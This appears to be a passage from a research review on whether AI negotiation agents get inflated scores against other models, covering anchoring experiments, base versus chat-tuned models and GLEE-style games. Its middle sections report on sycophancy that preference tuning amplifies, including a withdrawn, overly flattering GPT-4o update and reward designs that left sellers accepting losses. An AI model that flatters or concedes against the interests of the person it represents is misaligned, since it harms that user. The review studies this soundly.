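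In the numbers-only version of the house negotiation, at least one pair must have agreed on a price that left the buyer or the seller worse off than walking away. The standard deviation of the agreed prices was $10,400, but it could not have been much above $5,000 if every price had been between $225,000 and $235,000, the range in which neither side loses. One or two extreme prices, perhaps typing errors, would be enough to produce that figure, so it doesn't show how often people made such deals. Still, the right human benchmark for the rate of such deals is probably a little above zero. The strongest models in Liang and Xu's study never made such deals, so they may already do better than people on this measure, though that alone wouldn't make them tough opponents.

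### When people bargain with the model

Most of this evidence comes from people bargaining with people and models bargaining with models. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (2026), Vaccaro and Curhan review how results compare across human, mixed and model-only negotiations, and call the evidence mixed. They count Qian and colleagues' experiment among the studies that point to strong connections and the Kirshner experiments among those that point to important differences. But Qian and colleagues found similar totals and very different offers, so their experiment could fit either group.

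In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) put people and a GPT-based agent in the same negotiation. Two players had at most three stages to divide 100 points. If the responder refused an offer, the roles switched and the points lost value. If the players had not agreed by the end, both got nothing. Each person played ten rounds.

People offered less to the AI agent than to other people, but they didn't reach agreement with it significantly later. Lower offers would normally lead to more refusals and later deals, so the agent may have been readier than a person to accept a poor offer. This evidence is indirect, because the players also swapped roles and the timing of a deal depends on both sides' decisions.

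A study of supply contracts by Chen and Huang, which Fu and colleagues summarise, suggests that models do not concede more than people. When human retailers bargained with model suppliers, the outcomes in most conditions resembled those between people. When the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the model suppliers got higher prices than human suppliers typically do. However, Liang and Xu note that these suppliers needed outside guidance about their minimum acceptable profit to behave stably. A model whose instructions set a firm minimum may be much less pliable than one that has to find its own.

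These results fit the mismatch view better than the view that models generally concede more. GPT-4o gave away more than people when it made proposals, and small OpenAI models did badly as sellers but well as buyers. Chen and Huang's suppliers sometimes did better than people. The best support for the inflation view is the models' readiness to close deals, but nobody in these studies gave the newest models and people the same poor offers to see which would refuse.

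Fu and colleagues' result also makes inflated scores harder to interpret. If people make lower offers to an AI agent than to another person, the agent will score worse against people than against models, even when the models are as tough as people are with each other. Part of the gap between the two scores would then come from people being harder on machines. To separate this effect from that of pliable model opponents, a test would need a third group, in which people bargain with the agent while believing it is human.

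## Do first offers pull model negotiators further than people?

People's final deals follow their opening offers closely. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. The average correlation between the size of the first offer and the value of the final deal was 0.62, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This is the human baseline for the model studies below.

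### Measuring the pull

Suppose a seller opens at $200, $220 and $240 in three negotiations over identical bicycles, and settles at $160, $170 and $180. Each extra dollar in the opening offer adds 50 cents to the final price, so the *slope* is 0.5. The correlation is 1 because the three pairs of prices fall on a straight line that slopes upward.

Now suppose a tougher group of buyers faces the same openings and pays $160, $161 and $162. The correlation is still 1, but the slope is only 0.05. The slope measures how far an opening pulls the price, while the correlation measures how reliably the price follows it. They are related by

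slope = correlation × (spread of final prices ÷ spread of opening offers)

where "spread" means the standard deviation. A high correlation among models could therefore go with a small pull, or a low correlation among people with a large one.

Both measures can also mislead when the negotiators choose their own opening offers. A seller with a better bicycle will ask for more and get more, even from a buyer who ignores the asking price. The clearest test changes only the opening offer.

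Anchoring is also different from favouring whichever offer arrives first. An agent that collects three quotes for a repair and takes the first without comparing them shows an order effect, and the amount may not matter. Anchoring occurs when reading a quote of $300 leads the agent to pay the next repairer more than it otherwise would. Researchers can test for the order effect by shuffling the quotes and for anchoring by changing the amounts.

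### How people respond to an ambitious opening

Results for people vary widely around the average of 0.62. The average was 0.67 when the two sides' interests were directly opposed, as in haggling over a price, and 0.42 when some issues allowed trades that helped both sides. Converted to correlations, Petrowsky and colleagues' estimates imply that the true figure lies between about 0.14 and 0.82 in 80% of settings. A correlation of 0.8 in a model study would therefore still be within the human range.

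The average may also be too high, since journals tend to publish positive findings. One statistical correction for this lowers the correlation to about 0.38. The advantage of making the first offer at all, rather than making a bigger one, is less certain. It was moderate before correction and close to zero under two of the correction methods.

IMD's *The start of the deal* estimates that first movers come out ahead in roughly 60% of negotiations and that ambitious openings beat moderate ones about 75% of the time. But opening first can backfire on someone who knows less than the other side. For example, a seller who doesn't know that the buyer would pay $500 might ask for $300, which anchors the price too low. *When your anchor sinks your boat* (2017) reports that the second mover has an advantage when information is unequal, even when the two sides' interests are directly opposed.

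Among people, ambitious first offers also led to more failed negotiations and left recipients less satisfied. In two further experiments by Petrowsky and colleagues, anger explained both effects. The evidence on failed negotiations is thin, because only seven of the 90 studies measured them.

Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School argues that ambitious openings look better than they are when failed negotiations are left out, and that study participants may be keener to agree than real negotiators (Program on Negotiation, *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*). Nearly all the results that Petrowsky and colleagues pooled came from laboratory experiments, written scenarios or classroom exercises. Real buyers may therefore be harder to anchor than the human baseline suggests.

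### Sellers with instructions to open high

None of the four model studies in the rest of this section included human negotiators, so they can show that models anchor, but not that models anchor more than people do.

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest direct test of the tactic in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models*. They took 161 items from a dataset of online classified ads and had two models bargain over each item twice, for 322 simulations per condition. Both sides had a target price. In one condition, the seller got an explanation of the anchoring effect and an instruction to open above its target. In another, the buyer also got a warning about the tactic and advice, such as to reply with a low counteroffer.

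The table shows where the price settled on average, with the buyer's target at 0% and the seller's at 100%. The percentages are calculated from the study's published scores. The first four models bargained with copies of themselves. The last two, which are reasoning-trained, bought from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 respectively.

| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
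|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 | 69% | 97% | 83% |
| o1 | 55% | 83% | 69% |
| QwQ | 50% | 67% | 49% |

Every buyer paid more when the seller opened high, and GPT-4o paid almost exactly the seller's target price. Takenami and colleagues conclude that anchoring affects models much as it affects people, but they base the comparison on the direction of the effects in earlier human research.

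The published figures allow a rough comparison between models and people. Researchers often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two group averages by the typical spread within the groups. On that measure, opening high had an effect of about 0.9 to 1.7 on the four models without reasoning training. Petrowsky and colleagues' average for ambitious against moderate openings is 1.14, which is within that range.

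However, the human figure depends on how far apart the two openings are. For openings that differ by 10%, the effect predicted from the human data is only 0.45. Takenami and colleagues don't report the average difference in their simulations, but in their main example the anchoring seller opened about 8% higher than the ordinary one. If that is typical, the models moved much further than people would have.

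This is the best evidence here that models are easier to anchor than people, but it is weak. The buyers had no reservation value, and their instructions allowed them to pay more for a really good item or for extra perks. Takenami and colleagues included that line to keep negotiations from breaking down, so a buyer who paid the seller's full target did not violate its instructions. The seller's instructions also told it to use anchoring, which could have made it bargain harder after its opening offer too.

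### The apartment that cost $300 more

Takenami and colleagues' main example shows why the seller's later behaviour matters. A GPT-4o seller wanted $2,550 for an apartment, and a GPT-4o buyer wanted to pay $1,530. These were the prices each side named:

| Turn | Ordinary seller | Seller with anchoring instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Seller opens | $2,550 | $2,750 |
| Buyer replies | $1,530 | $1,530 |
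| Seller's second price | $2,300 | $2,650 |
| Buyer's second price | $1,900 | $1,900 |
| Seller's third price, which the buyer accepts | $2,150 | $2,450 |

The opening offer rose by $200 and the final price rose by $300, a slope of 1.5. If the two sides had met halfway between their first offers, the price would have risen by $100. Part of the increase probably came from the seller's second move, when it conceded $250 in the ordinary negotiation but only $100 in the other.

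Anchoring usually means that a high opening offer draws the counteroffer upwards, but this buyer offered $1,530 and then $1,900 in both negotiations. The outcomes differed because the buyer then accepted whatever the seller asked for next, which looks more like a readiness to agree than like anchoring. The anchoring seller's deal may also have been slightly better, because that seller mentioned that it could include utilities or offer a more flexible lease. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it can't show how often the same thing happened in the other simulations.

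Takenami and colleagues also gave the models a satisfaction questionnaire that psychologists use with human negotiators. GPT-4o buyers rated the negotiation slightly higher when the seller opened high, even though they paid more. Their average rating of the process, for example, rose from 5.30 to 5.42 out of 7. Ratings also rose slightly for Llama 3 buyers and barely changed for the other two models. Petrowsky and colleagues found that people tend to be less satisfied when they receive ambitious offers.

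A model's answers to a questionnaire aren't good evidence of how it would act, and the ratings changed when the researchers asked again later. But if model buyers really don't mind greedy openings, an aggressive agent would avoid one of the penalties it would face with people. That could inflate its score even if its first offers pulled models no further than they pull people.

### Whether o1 resisted the anchor

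Takenami and colleagues picked 50 cases in which the seller made the same opening offer to a GPT-4o buyer and to an o1 buyer. In 35 of them, o1 got the lower price. In one, the seller opened at $2,850 for an apartment, and GPT-4o paid $2,400 while o1 paid $1,950.

In all 50 cases the buyer had received the warning and the advice, so this result doesn't show that o1 is much harder to anchor without them. When the buyer had neither, the high opening raised o1's average price by 28 percentage points on the scale in the first table, about as much as it raised GPT-4o's (26 points). GPT-4o had less room to do worse, since it was already paying 99% of the way to the seller's target.

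o1 also got better prices from ordinary sellers. Some of its 35 wins would therefore have happened without any special resistance to anchoring. What the study does show is that o1 made better use of the warning.

QwQ better supports the idea that reasoning helps. Its developer built it from Qwen2.5, and it lost less than Qwen2.5 to the high opening offer even without a warning. When warned, it paid no more than it did to an ordinary seller.

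### Changing the opening price directly

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, ran a test closer to the bicycle example. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, has model buyers and sellers bargain under nine kinds of market conditions. In the simplest market, they set the seller's opening price for a camera at either $550 or $520, and in a third version they let the buyer name the first price. These are the average final prices, with the slopes they imply:

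| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Slope | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | 0.42 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | 0.49 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | 0.18 | $485.60 |

For the two Pro models, lowering the opening price by $30 lowered the final price by $12 to $15, a slope of 0.4 to 0.5. That isn't obviously excessive, since the slope would be 0.5 if the buyer always made the same first offer and the two sides then met in the middle. A buyer who doesn't know the seller's costs might also reasonably treat a lower opening price as a sign that the seller could go lower still.

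The slope for Gemini 1.5 Flash is much smaller, yet it paid the most in all three versions, so a buyer can bargain badly without being especially sensitive to the opening offer. Oh and colleagues conclude that buyers may gain by naming the first price, but Flash paid slightly more when it did.

Each slope comes from only two opening prices, and the published averages have no margins of error, so the $5 difference for Flash could be due to chance. The models are also several generations old. People took part in AgoraBench only as judges, who compared transcripts and chose the better negotiation.

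The same paper describes a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and later returned to $480 and made the deal. This habit seems less human, because people buying something normally raise their offers as they approach agreement. By lowering its offer and then raising it again, the model weakened any anchor it had set.

### Knowing what the other side wants

A negotiator who knows the other side's priorities should need to rely less on the first number mentioned. Cosentino and colleagues tested whether this holds for models.

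The researchers had Alibaba's Qwen3-235B play both sides of a car sale with ten terms, including the price, delivery date, model and warranty. Each side had its own random weights, which set how important each term was to it. They gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations in each of these four conditions.

The models mostly interpreted the lists correctly. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the priorities that informed buyers attributed to the seller in their written reasoning were right. But the information did little to improve the informed side's result. On a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is the ideal deal, informing only the seller raised the buyer's average result from 0.65 to 0.72 and lowered the seller's from 0.45 to 0.40, apparently because the seller used the list to decide what to concede.

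In the 123 negotiations where the two sides settled on a sedan, the first price either side mentioned predicted the final price much better than how much either side cared about price. This is stronger evidence of anchoring than a correlation between opening and final prices alone would be. If the opening price mattered only because it reflected the negotiators' priorities, those priorities should also have predicted the final price, and they hardly did.

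Still, weak links between priorities and price are partly to be expected. Price made up only 17% of what the buyer cared about, so a sensible buyer might accept a high price in return for the right car and warranty. But the sellers didn't reliably make such trades. When they gave up their preferred model or interior, the final price was within about $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead.

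The instructions also told both sides that making a deal was important and that they should seriously consider reasonable offers. Negotiators under that pressure have less reason to move the price far from where it starts, and people given the same instructions might behave the same way.

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to make the models bargain more deliberately. Before each offer, both sides had to write down something to concede, something to demand in return, and the resulting package. With this template, informed negotiators failed to reach a deal 20% of the time, up from 13%, and their deals were no more efficient. When the researchers repeated the experiments with another model, DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller again helped the buyer, and the template again failed to help. They don't report how opening prices related to final prices for DeepSeek-R1, so the anchoring result applies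 only to Qwen3.

### When the opening reveals a secret

Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations produced the highest correlations of all, but most of the pattern has little to do with anchoring. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. These are the correlations between the opening terms and the final ones:

| Who opened | Quantity | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 0.911 | 0.862 |
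| Seller | 0.164 | 0.381 |

Buyers' openings appear to have a far stronger pull than sellers', but combining two groups of buyers would produce a high correlation between openings and final quantities even if nobody were anchored. Only the buyer knew the expected sales, which were about 80 units for half the buyers and about 40 for the other half. When buyers opened, the first group asked for 77.8 units on average and the second for 41.6. The final quantities also differed between the groups, because buyers who expected to sell more needed more stock.

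Sellers didn't know which kind of buyer they faced, so they opened at 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two. The final quantity then had to rise for one group and fall for the other, which made the correlation low.

Separating the two groups of buyers removes most of the gap:

| Who opened | Buyer's expected sales | Quantity | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 80 units | 0.349 | 0.687 |
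| Buyer | 40 units | 0.310 | 0.628 |
| Seller | 80 units | 0.435 | 0.725 |
| Seller | 40 units | 0.269 | 0.478 |

These correlations are moderate to strong, and all fall within the wide range that Petrowsky and colleagues' estimates imply for people. The comparison is loose because the human figures use the overall value of the deal instead of each term separately. It is no longer clear that buyers' opening offers have a stronger effect than sellers'.

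Making the first offer also gave the models little advantage. Buyers took 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. If models were unusually easy to anchor, going first should have helped more, unless models tend to open with offers too modest to anchor the other side.

Gemini 3 Pro's results are a reason to take this exception seriously. It typically opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. Against the best OpenAI and Alibaba models in the study, it averaged 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, the highest in both roles. Liang and Xu attribute this partly to its aggressive openings and its opponents' softer counteroffers. But Gemini differs from the other models in many ways besides its opening offers, and nobody tested whether its share would fall if it were given a modest opening.

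### A test that could settle it

One experiment by Petrowsky and colleagues already provides most of what a direct comparison between models and people would need. In it, 1,052 people played a buyer who could pay at most $25 million for a pharmaceutical plant. The seller opened at $21 million, $26 million, $31 million or $36 million, and a script then rejected every counteroffer below that opening, up to the buyer's fourth and last. Because the seller follows a script, a model could play the buyer with no other change to the experiment.

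A researcher could then compare how much the buyer's last offer rises with the seller's opening offer for people and for models. The three highest openings also exceed the most the buyer may pay, so the same experiment would show how often a high anchor leads people and models to accept a deal they should refuse.

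## Does assistant training make a model a softer counterparty?

In the apartment negotiation, the GPT-4o buyer accepted the seller's third price whether it was $2,150 or $2,450. Supporters of the inflation view would blame assistant training for that readiness to agree. Their explanation has four steps:

1. The people who rank a model's answers prefer those that agree with the user.
2. Preference tuning turns their rankings into a reward for agreeing.
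3. The reward makes the model agree more often.
4. In a negotiation, the model treats its opponent like a user and gives way.

Good evidence from conversations with users supports the first three steps. The fourth is mostly conjecture, and some results from repeated games suggest the opposite.

### How a taste for agreement becomes a habit

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

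Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested whether reward models pick up this preference, using questions in which the user states a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

Training then amplifies whatever the reward favours. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores higher than every correcting answer by the same amount d, and

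odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(βd)

where β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If βd is 1, a model that used to agree 20% of the time will agree about 40% of the time. But a model that agreed only 1% of the time will still agree less than 3% of the time. If the same thing happens in bargaining, training would mostly affect close calls. A seller might accept a thin profit much more often and still almost never accept a loss.

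The researchers checked the direction of the effect by drawing several answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on questions where agreement earned a higher reward, and less sycophantic on the others.

Commercial models have shown the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

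The habit may also come from sources other than raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training in which a more sycophantic model wrote all the preferred answers and a less sycophantic one wrote all the rejected answers. The trained model became more sycophantic, even though individual examples didn't look sycophantic. A developer who trains on another model's answers could therefore pass on the habit by accident.

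None of this evidence comes from negotiations. Preference tuning rewards agreement with the user, and a user whose car the assistant is selling wants a high price, so a rater might well prefer the answer that holds out for more money.

### Whether the habit extends to opponents

The usual set-up puts the opponent's messages where the user's would normally go, as in Albayaydh and Zhao's sample code, and this blurs the difference between a user and an opponent. The closest evidence on whether this matters comes from debates, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again.

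*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) examined whether models defer to other models as they do to users. Some agents switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after reading the other agents' responses. A prompt that rewarded correct answers did not make these switches less common. The habit of agreeing may have been too strong for the prompt to override, or the agents may have found bad arguments convincing. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes other work in which sycophancy between agents led them to agree too early and left them less accurate than a single model.

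A model that defers to other agents in a debate could still hold firm in a negotiation. Debating agents are supposed to reach the right answer together, so they should take each other's views seriously, whereas a negotiator is instructed to get a good price from someone who wants the opposite. A useful test would be to run the same negotiation twice, with the opponent's messages in the user's slot the first time and in a quoted document the second time.

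### Base models are better at predicting people

Eilam Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) made the largest comparison of models before and after assistant training in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They tested 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and a chat-tuned model from the same developer, to see which of the two better predicted 10,050 decisions by real people. Itai Shapira, who led the work on reward models, is a different researcher.

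Most of the decisions came from GLEE, a collection of economic games that people play in ordinary language. In its bargaining game, two players divide a sum that loses value each round. In its negotiation game, they haggle over the price of an object. In its persuasion game, a seller who may be lying recommends a product in each of 20 rounds, and the human player decides whether to buy. The people were playing against language models but weren't told so, and the website showed only a name such as "Alice".

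The other decisions came from 195 people who played ten rounds each of two matrix games, in which a table gives the payoffs for every combination of moves. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and one in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules, the person's role and the conversation so far. They didn't ask the model to write a reply. They read off the probability that it gave to each possible decision as the next word, and calculated

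probability of accepting = p(accept) ÷ [p(accept) + p(reject)]

For example, if "accept" has a probability of 0.54, "reject" has 0.36 and other words share the rest, the result is 0.60. The model whose probabilities correlated better with what people did won the comparison. The researchers left out a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the possible decisions, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. That left 235 comparisons:

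| Game | Human decisions | Base model better | Chat-tuned model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

Prompt format doesn't explain the result. Base models still won by about five to one whether both models received plain text or the chat format that only the tuned model had learned. Telling the models to act selfishly, emotionally or naively also made little difference.

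However, the result reversed when there was no history to respond to. In a separate set of 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, the chat-tuned model won 57 comparisons and the base model 14, or 4.1 to 1. Chat-tuned models also won 62 to 28 at predicting choices between lotteries, which involve no opponent at all. Even within the GLEE games, they did better in the first round:

| Game | Round one, base : chat-tuned | Later rounds, base : chat-tuned |
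|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 : 61 | 82 : 4 |
| Persuasion | 23 : 30 | 31 : 8 |
| Negotiation | 33 : 39 | 56 : 1 |

Eilam Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning teaches models how people ought to behave. This helps the models predict play in one-shot matrix games, because people stay fairly close to the textbook solution there and the tuned models' predictions were closer to it than the base models'. Over several rounds, people bluff, hold grudges and return favours, which raters may not approve of. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, but the reversal between one-shot and multi-round games rules out the idea that tuning simply damages a model's ability to predict people.

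### Predicting a choice is different from making one

The study doesn't show that chat-tuned models are softer than people or that base models are about as tough as people, because a correlation ignores the overall level of acceptance. Suppose people accept three offers 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and a model accepts the same offers with probabilities of 60%, 75% and 90%. The two sets of numbers are perfectly correlated, yet the model would accept far more often than people do.

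A model can predict people's choices well and still not negotiate the way they do. If people accept an offer 60% of the time, the best prediction is 60%, but a model that always takes its most probable action would accept it every time. In a live negotiation, the model also has to make its own offers and deal with the consequences of its earlier moves, whereas in this test it always continued a history that a person had helped to create.

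A researcher could still use the same data to test whether assistant training makes models softer. For each pair of base and chat-tuned models, they could compare each model's average probability of accepting with the share of the same offers that people accepted. If assistant training makes models pliable, the chat-tuned models should accept more often than both people and their own base models.

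In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured the probability each model assigned to people's actual responses in hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. This measure does penalise a model for getting the level wrong. Models trained to follow instructions did worse than their base models by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.16.

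These effects are small and cover tasks from recognising words to making decisions. They make it more plausible that training moves models away from human behaviour, but a model that behaves less like a human could be a softer or a tougher negotiator.

### Cooperation falls when models imitate demonstrations

In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had models play the games themselves. They tested seven families of small models as base models, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on preferences or other rewards. At each stage, copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds.

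In one game, each player either keeps a sum or adds it to a shared pool, which the game multiplies and divides equally. Everyone does better if they all contribute, but each player earns more in that round by holding back. The other games in the table also reward cooperation in different ways. The figures show how often the models cooperated when they could see the last 40 rounds, averaged over the four published payoff levels:

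| Cooperative choice | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a shared pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Take less from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Pay to benefit the other players | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer for a task that helps everyone | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Join a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

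Cooperation fell with training, mostly during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning. Longer histories also reduced cooperation more in the trained models. When the researchers showed 40 past rounds instead of two, average cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after the last stage.

In the shared-pool game, models from the last training stage contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the supervised models in a single round, but 0.8 points less often in repeated play. The results varied widely between model families. The repeated-play result fits poorly with the claim that preference tuning makes models accommodating. One-off tests could miss it, because models from the last stage sometimes look more cooperative when there is only one decision to make.

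But holding back a contribution isn't the same as refusing a low price, and Affonso's results suggest that cooperation and concession don't always go together. The base models may also have been cooperating at random. In the game where players pay to benefit others, they cooperated about 54% of the time whatever the payoffs, which is close to chance. Some of the fall in cooperation could therefore come from trained models responding more to their incentives. This can't explain the whole fall, since base models cooperated far more than half the time in two of the other games.

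Later training can also make a model more cooperative. Liu and colleagues followed one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven training stages and found that a late round of instruction-following training raised its cooperation again.

### Models with instructions to be agreeable

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, varied how agreeable a model was and measured how much it conceded. A model playing a buyer demanded a refund from a model playing a seller, whose goal was to get the buyer to remove a bad review. The buyer's prompt described it as either highly agreeable (kind, cooperative and trusting) or highly disagreeable (harsh, suspicious and hostile). The seller had no personality prompt.

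The buyer began by asking for a full refund, so a later request for 60% counted as a concession of 40%. Agreeable buyers had conceded over 40% by the last turns, while disagreeable buyers stayed below 10% for most of the conversation. The agreeable buyers reached a deal 20% of the time and the disagreeable ones never did.

An agreeable disposition can therefore cause large concessions, as the sycophancy explanation requires. But the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models have this disposition, because it had no buyer without a personality prompt. An ordinary buyer might have conceded 10%, 40% or something in between.

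The deal rates are also weak evidence. They are all multiples of 10%, which suggests very few negotiations in each condition. Buyers prompted to be reserved and quiet also reached deals just as often as the agreeable ones.

### Other reasons a model might concede

Weak arithmetic explains many of the worst deals, but not most of the variation in how much models give away. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They instructed each model to check what a price was worth before acting. Every model nearly always recognised a loss, accepting one less than 1% of the time when a profitable deal was possible. But buyers' average share of the surplus ranged from 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 47% for o3.

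Pressure from the opponent mattered too. When no profitable deal existed, GPT-4.1 as the seller accepted a loss in 2.3% of negotiations on average, but in 11.5% when o3 was the buyer. A fixed rate of arithmetic errors wouldn't produce that difference, although a persistent buyer gives the seller more chances to make a mistake.

Poor planning is harder to separate from sycophancy. The informed sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' car sale may have been sycophantic, or they may just have forgotten to ask for something in return. The template that made them ask didn't help, so poor planning was probably at least part of the problem.

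A model that misreads its instructions can also look generous, even if it has no tendency to please the other side. Such a misreading may be why some sellers in Shah and colleagues' house negotiation revealed their minimum price. In one of the negotiations that Albayaydh and Zhao checked by hand, an agent mistakenly wrote "ACCEPT" at the end of its own counter-proposal.

A model may also have learned to value closing a deal for its own sake. Bergemann and colleagues saw this happen when they trained two small Qwen3 models to bargain. The models first imitated negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then practised against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning. These results are from negotiations with GPT-4.1:

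| Measure | Before this training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model's surplus share as buyer | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Larger model's deal rate as seller | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| Smaller model's loss-making sales when no good deal existed | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Imitation made the models tougher, but reinforcement learning then made them soft again, which the researchers blame on the reward. The outcome part of the reward was the model's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. A loss-making deal also scored zero, so a seller with a cost of 40 would get the same outcome reward for accepting 38 as for walking away.

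That explains why the model had no reason to avoid losses, but it doesn't fully explain the smaller model's results as a buyer. After imitation, it closed 69.8% of the possible deals and took 40.8% of the surplus in each, for an average of about 28% over all negotiations. After reinforcement learning, it would have averaged only 20.4% even if it had closed every deal. Its outcome reward therefore fell too, so something else must have gone wrong in training.

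Still, this is a second way for training to produce a soft negotiator, even if no rater prefers agreement. Rewarding an assistant for completing tasks could create the same bias. Varying the buyer's tone would be one way to tell the two causes apart. A sycophantic seller should concede more to a buyer who sounds upset, while a seller biased only toward closing the deal should respond mainly to signs that the buyer might leave.

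Not all models are quick to agree. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, the models' deals captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before counting the cost of delay, but only 66.2% after counting it. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer yet closed the fewest deals.

### Training can also make a model tougher

Models trained as assistants bargain in very different ways, which fits the mismatch view better than the idea that assistant training always makes models soft. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models as both buyers and sellers. Grok 4.20 and Doubao 2.0 Pro conceded quickly in either role, while Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.1 opened with the highest prices as sellers. Twelve of the 13 also captured more surplus as sellers than as buyers, the opposite of what the accommodating sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' study would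 suggest. However, even the toughest of these models could still be softer than people.

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) shows how much training on negotiation can change a model. Before the training, a small model trying to buy an item listed at $275 opened at its target price of $209, so any concession would take it above its target. It eventually paid the full $275. After the training, the model was more likely to reject bad offers and to concede on points of little value to it.

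## Do stronger and reasoning-trained models still give way?

If the strongest models no longer give way, an agent should take about the same share of the surplus from them as it takes from people. GPT-5 is one of the few models that have negotiated with both people and other models. Zhu and colleagues paired it with students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school, and with 12 other models.

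### GPT-5 against students and against models

In the first exercise, Main Street, students sold a small property and GPT-5 bought it. They negotiated only the price, which determined how they split a $200,000 surplus. Across 68 negotiations that ended in a deal, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus.

Half of these students faced plain GPT-5. The other half faced GPT-5 in "pro mode", in which extra prompts made it summarise the talks and write a private plan before each message. No models played Main Street against each other, but GPT-5 did haggle with other models over the price of a contractor's job:

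| GPT-5's share of the surplus | Plain | Pro mode |
|---|---|---|
| Against students (property sale) | 58.1% | 62.4% |
| Against models (contractor's job) | 63.1% | 60.3% |

The plain version of GPT-5 did 5 points better against models and the pro mode did 2 points worse, so these figures show no clear inflation.

These results also don't prove that GPT-5 outbargained the students, because the students were always the sellers. In the contractor negotiation, one role had such an advantage that two equally skilled models would have split the surplus about 62–38. If Main Street favours buyers as strongly, an average buyer would get about what GPT-5 got. Results from students playing Main Street against each other would have settled this, but Zhu and colleagues report none.

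The second exercise, Hire Talent, is more useful because both students and models played it. A recruiter and a candidate had to agree on seven issues, including salary and start date, and students were assigned their roles at random. GPT-5 in pro mode averaged 46.2% of the surplus over 40 deals, not significantly different from an even split.

For its results against models, Zhu and colleagues report only an average that combines Hire Talent with a licensing negotiation (60.3%, by coincidence the same figure as in Main Street). However, their skill ratings for Hire Talent alone imply these shares:

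| Opponent in Hire Talent | GPT-5's share |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% |
| Grok 3 | 52% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70% |
| o4-mini (high reasoning effort) | 82% |
| Average of all 12 models | 62% |
| Students | 46% |

That is an inflation of about 16 points. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's share against students is 37.1% to 55.5%, so the true inflation could be about 6 to 25 points, before allowing for errors in the ratings.

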